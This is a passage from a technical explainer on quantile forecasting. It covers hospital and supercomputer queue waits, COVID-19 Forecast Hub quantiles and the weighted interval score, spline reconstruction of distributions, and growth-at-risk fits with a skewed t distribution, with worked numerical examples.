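The formulas did better in every year, although the plain exponential's lead was about 1% in 2017 and 2019. Of the plain models, the log-normal brought the larger gain, so a formula with only empirical support can improve forecasts as much as one justified by a theorem.

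The comparison included a forest but no linear quantile regression, so it doesn't show that named distributions beat quantile regression in general. A forest estimates the shape of the distribution and the effects of the predictors from the data, while the plain exponential assumes a particular shape and simple effects. A linear quantile regression assumes simple effects but no shape, so including one would have shown which assumption helped. At registration in the British data, the forest's CRPS was only 3% lower than that of linear quantile regression. The plain exponential's lead over the forest at the American hospital was about the same size, but the hospitals and predictors differ too much to combine the figures.

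The pinball losses at separate quantile levels give some idea of where the advantage lies:

| Level | Boosted | Plain exponential | Forest | Symmetric, equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.74 |

The plain exponential is about 5% better than the forest at the 0.6 level but only equal to it at 0.8. Gürlek and colleagues report no higher level, so the study provides little evidence about very long waits. The last column comes from a boosted linear model of the average wait, with quantiles from a symmetric t-distribution that has the same spread for everyone. This badly chosen formula has almost four times the forest's loss at the 0.8 level, a far larger difference than the exponential's 5% gain at 0.6.

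Gürlek and colleagues also report a calculated 9.4% increase in patient satisfaction. This figure is the reduction in pinball loss at the 0.7 level, which an earlier field experiment had suggested for announced waits. They also estimate that flagging patients with chest pain who are likely to wait a long time could prevent 3,300 heart-attack deaths a year in the United States with the boosted model and 3,100 with the forest. Using simple historical averages would prevent 2,800, so most of the estimated benefit doesn't depend on the distribution.

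### Bounding a quantile without a formula

Researchers submit large computations to shared supercomputers as jobs, stating how many processors each job needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler holds each job until enough processors are free. Some jobs start within seconds and others wait for days. Brevik, Nurmi and Wolski, in *Predicting Bounds on Queuing Delay for Batch-scheduled Parallel Machines*, say that a queue with a mean wait of 24 hours could realistically start 75% of its jobs within 15 minutes.

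In 2006 they proposed a method that uses nothing but a ranked list of past waits. It gives an upper bound on a quantile, with a stated level of confidence. By definition, each wait has a 95% chance of being at or below the true 0.95 quantile (ignoring ties). The longest of n independent waits is below that quantile only if all of them are, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. For the ten invented waits this is 0.60, so the longest wait, 330 minutes, is an upper bound with only 40% confidence. For 95% confidence, 0.95ⁿ has to be at most 0.05:

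0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.0510, 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

So the method needs at least 59 waits, and with exactly 59 the bound is the longest of them. With more data, a shorter wait will do. The number of waits above the quantile follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. The m-th longest wait is a valid bound if there is at most a 5% chance that fewer than m waits exceed the true quantile:

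Σ C(n, j)·0.05ʲ·0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05, summing from j = 0 to m − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j waits from n. The second-longest wait qualifies once there are 93 waits, and the 39th-longest qualifies when there are 1,000.

In small samples, the bound tends to be far above the true quantile. If waits are exponential with a mean of 60 minutes, the true 0.95 quantile is 180 minutes. The bound averages 280 minutes when computed from 59 waits and about 195 when computed from 1,000.

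This calculation assumes that waits are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. Brevik and colleagues accept that neither is true. They argue that coverage should still be right in the long run even if waits are dependent. To detect changes in the distribution, they look for several waits in a row above the predicted bound. If waits were independent, three in a row would happen by chance once in 8,000 times (0.05³), so they treat such a run as a sign that the queue has changed and discard all but the latest 59 waits. They require a longer run when successive waits are correlated.

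### How often the bounds held

Brevik and colleagues replayed 1.1 million jobs from seven supercomputers, recorded at various times between 1996 and 2005. For each job, the method could use only the waits that had already ended. They divided the jobs by queue and by number of processors, which gave 55 groups with at least 1,000 jobs each. The rivals were two named distributions fitted by maximum likelihood, with the same rule for discarding old data. One was the log-normal. The other was the Weibull, for which

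P(Y > y) = exp(−(y/a)ᵏ)

With k = 1 this is the exponential, and with k below 1 the tail is heavier.

A method succeeded in a group if at least 95% of waits were within its bounds after rounding. The binomial method succeeded in 51 of the 55 groups, the Weibull in 52 and the log-normal in 36. The Weibull was as reliable as the binomial method, but its bounds were usually looser. Where both succeeded, the Weibull's bounds were tighter in only seven groups. Its typical overestimate, measured by root mean squared error, was 1.62 times the binomial method's in the median group.

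Even a loose bound on waiting time can be useful when queues differ enough. For much of 24 February 2005, the method gave a bound of 12 seconds for a job submitted to a supercomputer in Texas and almost four days for a job submitted to one in San Diego.

In *QBETS*, Nurmi, Brevik and Wolski (2007) repeated the comparison on 25 queues from 11 machines. They first gave each method the full history of all jobs in a queue. Then they added the rule for discarding old waits, automatic grouping of similar jobs, and a check for machines that seemed to be down. They also tested the log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait is equally likely to be anywhere between two limits. The table shows how many queues had at least 95% of waits within the bounds.

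| Method | Full history | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 6 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Log-normal | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Weibull | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Log-uniform | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The log-uniform method succeeds because its bounds are extremely conservative. If waits range from 10 seconds to 10 days, it puts the 0.95 quantile at 5.7 days, even if most jobs start within a minute. The binomial method gave tighter bounds in all 21 queues where both methods succeeded with the additions.

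In the first column, the binomial method failed in 19 queues when it used old and unrelated waits. Although the method doesn't use a formula, it still needs data that describe the current queue. The additions mattered more than the choice between a formula and ranked waits.

Nurmi and colleagues attribute the weakness of the named distributions to maximum likelihood, which fits the whole distribution at once. The many short waits therefore influence the estimated 0.95 quantile, and a few extremely long waits can shift it a long way. The researchers also found that waits usually had heavier tails than an exponential and often had two or more peaks, which none of the named distributions can produce.

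The counts are a little unfair to the Weibull, because the binomial method is designed to overestimate the quantile, while the Weibull had no safety margin in this test. Even a perfect formula would give estimates that are slightly too low about half the time, so success in 13 of 25 queues isn't strong evidence that the Weibull's shape was wrong. The grouping step also assumes exponential waits within each group, because this was quick to compute and separated the jobs well enough, even though nobody would trust so rough a formula for the 0.95 quantile.

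### Recent queue-time forecasts

Most later work on supercomputer queues predicts a single number. *Quantifying Uncertainty in HPC Job Queue Time Predictions* found that only one of 14 earlier studies had examined the uncertainty of its forecasts. *Hyperion* (2026) describes a research cluster that tells users their expected wait as soon as they submit a job. Its random forest explained 87% of the variance in waits, but only 33% without the time of submission as an input. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026) points to one reason these forecasts are difficult. Users state only the maximum time a job might run, so nobody knows how much work is in the queue.

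Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, found a more serious problem for any method that treats waits as independent. In two separate weeks of data from the French supercomputer Jean Zay, users often submitted bursts of identical jobs, sometimes more than 100 within five minutes. Over 40% of all jobs belonged to bursts in which the correlation between a job's wait and its place in the burst was above 0.8. In the October 2025 data, 100 such bursts accounted for 55% of the jobs and most of the long waits. Half of the remaining jobs started within about 45 seconds.

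Suppose a user submits 200 jobs at once and the scheduler starts one every three minutes. The binomial method gives all 200 the same bound, because none of them has started yet. If that bound is two hours, 41 jobs start in time and 159 start late. The method would then need about 3,000 successes to bring its coverage back to 95%. Brevik and colleagues saw failures like this, in which many jobs in the queue at the same time all had unusually long waits. The long-run guarantee may still hold, but it doesn't help the user who submitted the 200 jobs.

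Bursts can also make a forecasting model look better than it is. If an analyst picks test jobs at random, many will come from the same bursts as the training jobs, and the model can largely copy the waits of those training jobs. Garénaux and Bodin therefore advise handling bursts before splitting the data. The importance of submission time in the Hyperion forecasts could reflect real changes in demand, but a random split would produce the same pattern.

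### When a formula is worth assuming

Knowing the correct formula for a distribution makes quantile estimates more precise. If waits are exponential with a mean of 60 minutes, a forecaster who knows the formula can estimate the 0.95 quantile by multiplying the estimated mean by ln 20, about 3.0. With 1,000 patients, this estimate has a standard error of 5.7 minutes, compared with 8.3 for the sample quantile. The sample quantile would need about twice as many patients to be as precise. For the 0.99 quantile it would need almost five times as many, and for the 0.999 quantile about 21 times as many.

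Suppose instead that the waits are log-normal, still with a mean and standard deviation of 60 minutes. The true 0.95 quantile is then 167 minutes, but the exponential formula still gives 180, and more data does not remove this 13-minute error. The table shows the typical total error (root mean squared) in the estimated 0.95 quantile.

| Patients | Wrong formula (exponential) | No formula (sample quantile) |
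|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |

The two methods perform equally well at about 330 patients. With fewer patients, the wrong formula is the better choice because it is close to the truth and much less affected by chance.

A large hospital has far more than 330 patients, but not for every combination of predictors. It may have only a few dozen past visits by patients in their eighties with chest pain on a Monday evening. This shortage of similar visits is probably why formulas could still help with 190,000 visits in total. On a supercomputer, the relevant history can shrink to 59 waits after a change in the queue, which would normally favour a formula. But the distributions of waits differed so much in shape between queues that no single formula was close enough for all of them.

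A formula is most useful in the far tail, where it is also hardest to check. The exponential and log-normal distributions above have 0.95 quantiles only 13 minutes apart, yet the chance of waiting over eight hours is about 1 in 3,000 under the exponential and 1 in 560 under the log-normal. Data from a few hundred patients wouldn't be enough to tell which is right. The binomial method avoids choosing a formula but needs 299 waits to bound the 0.99 quantile with 95% confidence and 2,995 to bound the 0.999 quantile. It can never give a bound beyond the longest wait on record, so a forecaster who needs the probability of a longer wait has to assume a formula, at least for the tail.

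## COVID-19 forecasts: smooth curves through 23 quantiles

Epidemic forecasters describe nearly all of the distribution with quantiles and assume a formula only beyond the outermost ones. The best-documented case is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting weekly forecasts from university, government and industry teams in April 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub combined these into one forecast, which the CDC used in its official communications.

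The teams forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead for each state and territory and for the whole country. For each forecast they submitted 23 quantiles, at levels 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, then every 0.05 up to 0.95, and 0.975 and 0.99. Forecasts of hospital admissions used the same levels, while forecasts of cases used only seven. The hub required that quantiles not decrease as the level rose, so teams had to fix any crossing before they submitted.

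### Why the hub asked for quantiles

In earlier forecasting challenges for influenza and dengue, teams gave a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, such as 0 to 9 cases or 10 to 19. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that this wasn't practical for COVID-19 because the numbers varied so much between places and over time. If the bins were narrow enough for Wyoming, California would need far too many of them. Quantiles adjust automatically to the size of the numbers.

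The teams would have found it hard to agree on a common formula, because their models ranged from extrapolations of recent trends to simulations of how the disease spreads. Random samples from each forecast would have suited any model, but they take up more space. A full set of death forecasts for 58 locations and four weeks needs about 5,300 quantiles, while 1,000 samples for each location and week would come to 232,000 numbers.

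Separate quantiles for each week don't show how the weeks are related. If they imply a 10% chance that a hospital runs out of beds in each of two weeks, the chance that it runs out at least once could still be anything from 10% to 20%.

They also leave out the tails, so the hub couldn't use the logarithmic score, the usual measure in the influenza challenges. This score is the logarithm of the probability, or density, that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it needs a density everywhere, including beyond the 0.99 quantile. Bracher and colleagues point out that outcomes outside the range from the 0.01 to the 0.99 quantile are routine in a large project. With more than 50 states and territories, even perfect forecasts would have about one a week.

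Ray and colleagues illustrate the problem with a log-normal forecast whose median is about 55. They keep its 23 quantiles but replace its tails with those of a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. At an outcome of 300, the density is about a third of the original with the normal tail and twice the original with the Cauchy tail. A reader can't tell from the 23 quantiles which tail the forecaster had in mind.

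### The weighted interval score

The hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which needs only the quantiles. It treats the 23 quantiles as a median m and the ends of 11 central intervals. For example, the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are the ends of a 90% interval. If an interval runs from l to u and leaves a probability α outside, its interval score for an outcome y is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance from y to the interval, if y is outside it)

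The width penalizes vague forecasts, and the second term penalizes misses. With K intervals, the WIS is

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½)

This is an average of pinball losses in another form. Take the two ends of one interval, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If y is inside the interval, their pinball losses add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

If y is above u, they add up to

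(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

Both results equal (α/2)·IS, and the same holds for an outcome below l. The median's pinball loss is ½·|y − m|. The expression in square brackets is therefore the sum of all 2K + 1 pinball losses, and dividing it by K + ½ gives twice their average.

The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss, but over every level from 0 to 1, so the WIS approaches it as an evenly spaced grid becomes finer. The invented patient from the British example, whose wait is exponential with a mean of 60 minutes, shows how quickly. When a forecaster gives this patient's true quantile at level τ, the expected pinball loss is −60·(1 − τ)·ln(1 − τ). Doubling this and averaging over different grids gives:

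| Levels | Expected WIS (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Median only | 41.6 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 36.4 |
| 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 | 32.7 |
| 0.01, 0.02, … 0.99 | 30.3 |
| Every level (the CRPS) | 30.0 |
| The hub's 23 levels | 26.9 |

The hub's grid gives a score about 10% below the CRPS because its levels aren't evenly spaced. Four additional levels near the ends, where expected pinball losses are small, lower the average. This matters little for comparing forecasters who all use the same grid. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models both ways, the agreement was almost perfect.

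The choice between the WIS and the logarithmic score matters more. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one with a mean of 60 and the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. Suppose the outcome is 190. The forecast of 60 gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the forecast of 80 gets the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, a hospital that prepared for the 0.95 quantile would fall far short under either forecast, but it would have 128 beds under the forecast of 80 and only 118 under the other.

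That seems a good argument for using the WIS in planning, but the score can miss tails that are much too light. Two of the influenza models had such tails, and they did comparatively well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. The CRPS has the same weakness, and barely changed when the invented patient's upper bound was badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single misguided forecast could do great harm. Even so, *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts based on wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

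### Point masses and splines

Some uses of these forecasts need the whole distribution. Ray and colleagues describe a way to rebuild it from the quantiles, and Ray and Gerding (2024) provide this method in the free R package *distfromq*.

The package begins by looking for point masses, which are single values with a positive probability. A small state may have a real chance of no deaths in a week, just as some patients have no wait at all. Suppose the forecast quantiles are zero at every level up to 0.2 and positive from 0.25. The chance of zero is then at least 20% and less than 25%. If the user has chosen log-normal tails, which allow only positive values, the package sets this chance to 20%. It then rescales the other levels to describe the positive outcomes alone:

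new level = (τ − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.6 quantile of the whole forecast thus becomes the median of the positive part. Repeated values above zero are handled the same way, so a forecast of 3 at every level from 0.3 to 0.7 implies a 40% chance of exactly 3.

The package then draws a smooth CDF through the remaining points, using a monotone cubic spline. This is a chain of cubic curves, one for each gap between neighbouring quantiles, which meet with equal slopes and never fall. Let the gap run from q₁ to q₂ and have width w, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes at its ends, and let t be the fraction of the gap that lies below y. The curve is

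F(y) = τ₁ + (τ₂ − τ₁)(3t² − 2t³) + w·s₁·t(1 − t)² − w·s₂·t²(1 − t)

One simple method sets the slope at each quantile to the average slope of the straight lines on either side. For the invented patient, this gives 0.0041 per minute at the 0.75 quantile (83.2 minutes) and 0.0024 at the 0.85 quantile (113.8 minutes). The estimated chance of waiting at most 100 minutes is then 81.1%, which is correct to the first decimal place. A straight line gave 80.5%.

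The averaged slope can be too steep where a narrow gap meets a wide one. The curve would then rise past the next level and come back down, which would mean negative probabilities. The package adjusts the slopes to prevent this.

Differentiating the curve gives the density. Between 83.2 and 113.8 minutes, the density falls from 0.41% to 0.24% per minute, close to the true fall from 0.42% to 0.25%, while a straight line would give a constant 0.33%. The package calculates the curve at 20 extra points in each gap and joins the points with straight lines, because calculating quantiles directly from the smooth curve can cause numerical errors.

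### A tail from two quantiles

Beyond the outermost quantiles, the package assumes a location-scale family, a set of distributions that differ only in position and width. Each member has the form Y = a + bZ, where Z is a standard version of the distribution, a is the location and b is the scale. The normal distribution is the default. If the standard version has quantiles z₁ and z₂ at the two outermost levels, the forecast quantiles there must satisfy q₁ = a + bz₁ and q₂ = a + bz₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the scale, and the location follows:

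b = (q₂ − q₁) / (z₂ − z₁), a = q₂ − b·z₂

The highest two quantiles for the invented patient are 113.8 minutes at level 0.85 and 179.7 at level 0.95. The standard normal quantiles at these levels are 1.0364 and 1.6449, so

b = 65.9 / 0.6084 = 108.3, a = 179.7 − 178.2 = 1.5

The normal distribution's location is far below the patient's median of 41.6 minutes, but that doesn't matter because the package uses this distribution only above 179.7 minutes.

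The fitted tail gives a 1.4% chance of waiting more than 240 minutes, which is much closer to the true 1.8% than the 4.5% from spreading the probability evenly up to a bound of 840 minutes. Among patients in the tail, the average wait is 225 minutes under the fit and 510 under the bound, compared with a true average of 240. The fitted tail also adjusts to each patient's quantiles, unlike a shared upper bound.

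Further out, the normal tail is too light. It gives a 0.05% chance of waiting more than 360 minutes, when the true chance is 0.25%. The error is much smaller with the hub's grid, where the same formulas give 0.20% from exact quantiles at 0.975 and 0.99.

A normal lower tail can include impossible values. Fitting it to the patient's 0.05 and 0.15 quantiles, 3.1 and 9.8 minutes, gives a 2.7% chance of a negative wait. The log-normal option avoids this by applying the formulas to the logarithms of the quantiles. For this patient, however, it puts the chance of waiting more than 360 minutes at 0.5%, about twice the true probability.

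### Sharing out scarce supplies

A health department with too few ventilators has to divide them among hospitals before it knows how many each will need. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) shows why this decision requires more than a fixed list of quantiles.

Suppose the aim is to minimize the total expected shortage. Taking one unit from hospital A raises its expected shortage by roughly the probability that A needs more than it has. Giving that unit to hospital B lowers B's expected shortage by roughly the corresponding probability for B. If the two probabilities differ, moving a unit to the hospital with the higher probability reduces the total. The best division therefore makes the probabilities equal, so every hospital receives the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level where these quantiles add up to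 the supply.

In one of Gerding and colleagues' examples, two places have exponentially distributed needs with means of 1 and 4 units. With 10 units to share, the best division is 2 and 8, which leaves each place a 13.5% chance of running short. Each place gets its 0.865 quantile, a level that isn't on the hub's grid. With 25 units, the best division is 5 and 20, and the level is 0.993, which is in the tail. A computer can find the level by trial and error, but only if it can calculate the quantile at any level.

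Gerding and colleagues applied this to the hub's two-week-ahead forecasts of hospital admissions during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They imagined 15,000 units of some supply, with each admission needing one, and rebuilt the distributions with splines and normal tails. They then counted the shortage that perfect foresight would have avoided, averaged over 13 weeks:

| Method | Avoidable shortage (units) | Mean WIS |
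|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | none |
| Forecast with the best WIS | 526 | 67 |

Dividing the supply by population, without any forecast, beat every individual model. The WIS scores each state separately, while a good division depends on how the states compare. A forecast of twice the true value in every state would have a poor WIS but could still lead to a perfect division of the supply.

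The exercise was hypothetical, and it scored the teams on something they had not been asked to forecast. The teams also had not supplied the tails, which were rebuilt. Gerding and colleagues found that the rebuilding makes little difference when the level is inside the quantile grid, but could seriously distort a division when the level is in the tails. They suggest that a hub could ask forecasters to submit divisions directly.

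### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

The full CDF also matters when combining forecasts. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of average, using an example in which two teams forecast weekly admissions. One team's forecast is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other's is normal with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

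Averaging quantiles means taking the mean of the two forecasts at each level. The medians of 100 and 120 average to 110, and the result is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging probabilities means taking the mean of the two CDFs at each number of admissions, which gives a distribution with two peaks, one near each team's mean. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two means, or 62.5 + 100 = 162.5.

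| | Average of quantiles | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Chance of more than 125 | 2.3% | 8.2% |

Averaging quantiles gives a distribution that peaks at 110, a number that neither team considered especially likely. Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice of method should depend on why the forecasts differ. If each is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, averaging quantiles removes the error. If the forecasts represent different ways the epidemic could go, their disagreement is real uncertainty, and averaging probabilities keeps it. They also cite a theoretical result that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasts produces a combined forecast that is too wide, unless the forecasts are identical. The extra width can help when the individual forecasts are too narrow.

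Results from the hubs fit this fairly well. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report that simple averages of probabilities tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where models were more often overconfident, the best method was a trimmed average of probabilities, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts at each value before averaging.

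Those projections came from a separate project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which also collected 23 quantiles. The hub had to construct CDFs to average probabilities. According to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, it joined the quantiles with straight lines and assigned no probability below the 0.01 quantile or above the 0.99 quantile. For the invented patient, cutting off the top 1% this way would lower the mean by only 0.6 minutes, but it would rule out every wait longer than 276 minutes.

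For short-term forecasts, Ray and colleagues found that the choice between a mean and a median mattered a lot. The Forecast Hub initially took the mean of the teams' quantiles at each level, then switched to the median in July 2020. As with the ten waits, a single extreme value can shift the mean a long way but barely moves the median. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a backlog of old deaths all at once, and some teams' forecasts for the state became extremely high. In most of the comparisons, the median had both a better average WIS and a better worst case. With medians, it also matters little whether the forecasts are combined by quantile or by probability. A forecast's CDF at y is at least τ exactly when its quantile at τ is at or below y, so with an odd number of forecasts the two medians are the same distribution.

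Giving more weight to teams with good records improved the forecasts of deaths from May 2021 to March 2022 but worsened those of cases. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid rise in cases at the start of the Delta wave. Its weight grew as a result, but it kept predicting growth as the wave receded.

### Quantiles and samples in current hubs

Many later projects share software and data formats with the Forecast Hub's successors. Shandross and colleagues count over a dozen hubs that used this common system in 2024–2025. The system's package for combining forecasts, *hubEnsembles*, accepts bin probabilities and random samples as well as quantiles, and it can pool the first two directly without rebuilding a CDF. If each sample is a complete path over several weeks, the samples also preserve the relationship between the weeks, so a hospital could calculate the share of paths in which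 it runs out of beds at least once.

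## Growth and inflation at risk: fitting one formula to several quantiles

Most economic forecasts give a single number for next year's growth or inflation, but central banks also want to know how bad growth could be or how high inflation could go. Growth at risk is a low quantile of future growth, often at level 0.05 or 0.1, or the average of the outcomes below it. Inflation at risk is usually a high quantile of future inflation, though very low inflation can also be a concern. Deep recessions are further from normal growth than booms are, so growth has its long tail on the low side, and the method has to allow skew in either direction.

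Economists also have much less data than hospitals. There were only 172 quarters from 1973 to 2015, and few of them were crises. Economists therefore commonly estimate four quantiles and fit a named distribution to them.

### Financial conditions and bad quarters

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2019, estimated quantiles of US GDP growth over the next quarter and the next year. They used two predictors, current growth and the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index. The index combines 105 measures of financial activity and is positive when conditions are tighter than average. Each quantile level τ has its own three coefficients:

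Q(τ) = b₀ + b₁·(current growth) + b₂·(financial conditions)

When financial conditions tighten, the low quantiles of future growth fall a lot and the high quantiles barely move. At both ends, the slope on financial conditions differs from the least-squares slope at the 10% significance level. The slope on current growth is about the same at every quantile, so current growth helps predict the middle of the distribution but is little help in predicting its shape. *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), the researchers' own summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the least-squares relationship comes mainly from quarters with extremely tight financial conditions.

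The high quantiles are stable because tighter conditions lower expected growth but also widen the range of likely outcomes, and the two effects cancel out. A one-standard-deviation rise in forecast volatility goes with a fall of 0.8 standard deviations in the next quarter's forecast mean. Suppose growth is normally distributed, with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points in easy conditions, and a mean of 1.4% and a standard deviation of 3 points in tight ones. The 0.95 quantile is 6.3% in both cases, but the 0.05 quantile falls from −0.3% to −3.5%.

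Both of these distributions are symmetric, but if the two conditions are equally common, the pooled growth rates have a longer tail on the low side. So a skewed history of growth doesn't prove that the forecast for any one quarter should be skewed.

### Four quantiles and four parameters

To get a full distribution, Adrian and colleagues fitted a skewed t distribution, which has a location μ, a scale σ, a skewness parameter α and a tail parameter ν. With z = (y − μ)/σ, its density is

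f(y) = (2/σ)·t(z; ν)·T(αz·√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1)

Here t is the density of Student's t distribution, a symmetric bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and T is its CDF. When α is negative, the factor T is above one half for low outcomes and below one half for high ones, so it moves probability to the low side. A positive α does the reverse. The values of T at z and −z add up to 1, so doubling the product keeps the total probability at 1. With α = 0 the result is an ordinary t distribution, and if ν is also infinite it is a normal distribution.

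For each quarter, they chose the four parameters to minimize

Σ [Q(τ) − F⁻¹(τ; μ, σ, α, ν)]², summing over τ = 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95

where F⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the skewed t. Four parameters can usually match four quantiles almost exactly, and in the three quarters that the researchers plotted, the fitted curve passed through all of them. But an exact match leaves no information to test whether the shape is right. The estimated median isn't one of the four targets either.

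The parameter ν has a large effect on the tails, but its fitted value depends on how far the outer two quantiles are from the inner two. For a normal distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the four quantiles are −5.6%, −1.7%, 3.7% and 7.6%. If the outer two were each 0.9 points further out, the best symmetric fit would have ν = 5, and the chance of growth below −15% would rise from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 260. Errors of this size are plausible, because the standard error of the 0.05 quantile is about 0.65 points even with 170 independent quarters and no predictors.

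This matters for expected shortfall, the average growth rate in the worst 5% of outcomes:

(1/0.05)·∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, integrating from 0 to 0.05

Every value in that average lies below the lowest estimated quantile, so the average depends on the formula for the tail. It also depends on the range over which the code evaluates the skewed t. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, point out that the original program uses only values between −15% and 10%. Without these limits, the higher moments of the distribution, which measure skewness and the weight of the tails, are far more extreme. In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP fell at an annual rate of roughly 30%, well below the lower limit.

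The IMF uses the two-step method to monitor risks to growth, and the New York Fed uses it in *Outlook-at-Risk*, which publishes monthly distributions for US growth, unemployment and inflation. The New York Fed combines professional forecasts with a measure of financial stress and fits a distribution to the 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles, which are easier to estimate than the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. In November 2019, it estimated the 0.1 quantile of average growth over the next four quarters at −0.1%.

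### One peak or two

A skewed t distribution always has one peak. Mitchell and colleagues object that the quantile regressions may imply two, for instance one for a recession and one for continued growth. Matching only four quantiles can discard the evidence of a second peak, because the fit uses no quantiles between 0.25 and 0.75, where half of the probability lies.

Suppose a forecaster estimates eight quantiles:

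| Level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (%) | −5.6 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The first, second, seventh and eighth quantiles match those of the normal distribution above, so the four-quantile fit returns that distribution, which peaks at 1%. The fit gives a 29% chance of growth between −0.6% and 2.4%. The full set of quantiles gives only 10%, with most of the remaining probability bunched on either side of that range. The estimated chance that the economy shrinks is 40% with the fit and 47% with the eight quantiles joined by straight lines.

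Mitchell and colleagues propose a method that doesn't impose a single peak:

1. Estimate 19 quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.95, and sort any that cross.
2. Draw the same number of random values from a uniform distribution between each pair of neighbouring quantiles. For 20,000 draws in total, this means 1,000 per gap.
3. Beyond each end, draw the remaining 1,000 values from the tail of a normal distribution that matches the two outermost quantiles, as the default in *distfromq* does.

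Between the quantiles, this method is the same as the one Arora and colleagues used for hospital waits, but it uses normal tails instead of fixed bounds.

The method produced clearly two-peaked distributions for 2008 when applied to the same data and predictors. A statistical test rejected a single peak far more often when the model included financial conditions, especially in recessions. Two other studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite support the finding. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone themselves found several peaks when financial conditions were tight, in a 2021 paper that did not use quantile regression. The other study found several peaks in the combined forecasts of professional economists around turning points such as the Great Recession.

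The peaks make little difference to growth at risk. Expected shortfall was very similar under the two methods throughout the sample, and under both it varied much more than the average of the best 5% of outcomes, so the original finding about the lower tail holds. The difference between the methods might still matter to a policymaker preparing for a recession, because two peaks suggest that the forecast in the middle is one of the less likely outcomes.

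### When data are few

With 170 quarters and 19 levels, only eight or nine observations fall between neighbouring quantiles, so chance typically changes the width of each gap by about a third. Because the uniform method sets the density in each gap to 0.05 divided by the gap's width, a gap that is too narrow by chance creates a false peak in the density. Fitting a skewed t distribution to the quantiles smooths out these chance variations.

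Mitchell and colleagues tested this risk on simulated data. In samples of 25 observations from a normal distribution, the test wrongly found more than one peak about a third of the time. The error rate fell to 12% with 50 observations and to zero with 250. When the true distribution had two peaks, the uniform method was much more accurate than the skewed t. In samples of 100 observations, its average loss in log score relative to the true density was 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the skewed t. For distributions with one peak, the two methods were about equally accurate.

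These results are only partly reassuring about GDP because the simulated regressions had no predictors. The distribution for late 2008 depends on where 19 separately estimated lines lie at an extreme value of the financial conditions index. Few quarters have values near it, so the relevant sample is much smaller than 170. The researchers also suggest that the long lower tail in recessions may partly reflect weak predictors. Better ones might shift the whole forecast down instead of stretching its lower end. When they added predictors, the forecasts became more accurate and perhaps a little more symmetric, but the signs of several peaks remained.

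The skewed t also needs fewer quantiles. The uniform method became much less accurate with only the four levels that Adrian and colleagues used, because it spread half of the probability evenly over one wide gap between quantiles. Using 99 levels didn't help either, because the extreme quantiles were too noisy. A forecaster with only four quantiles can hardly avoid assuming some formula for the distribution's shape.

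### Ninety-nine quantiles of inflation

Inflation data are monthly, which makes a finer grid more practical. In *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl (2024) used US consumer prices from 1960 to 2022 to forecast the inflation rate over 12 months. Their quantile regressions include a Lasso penalty, like the one in Q-Lasso, to choose among many possible predictors.

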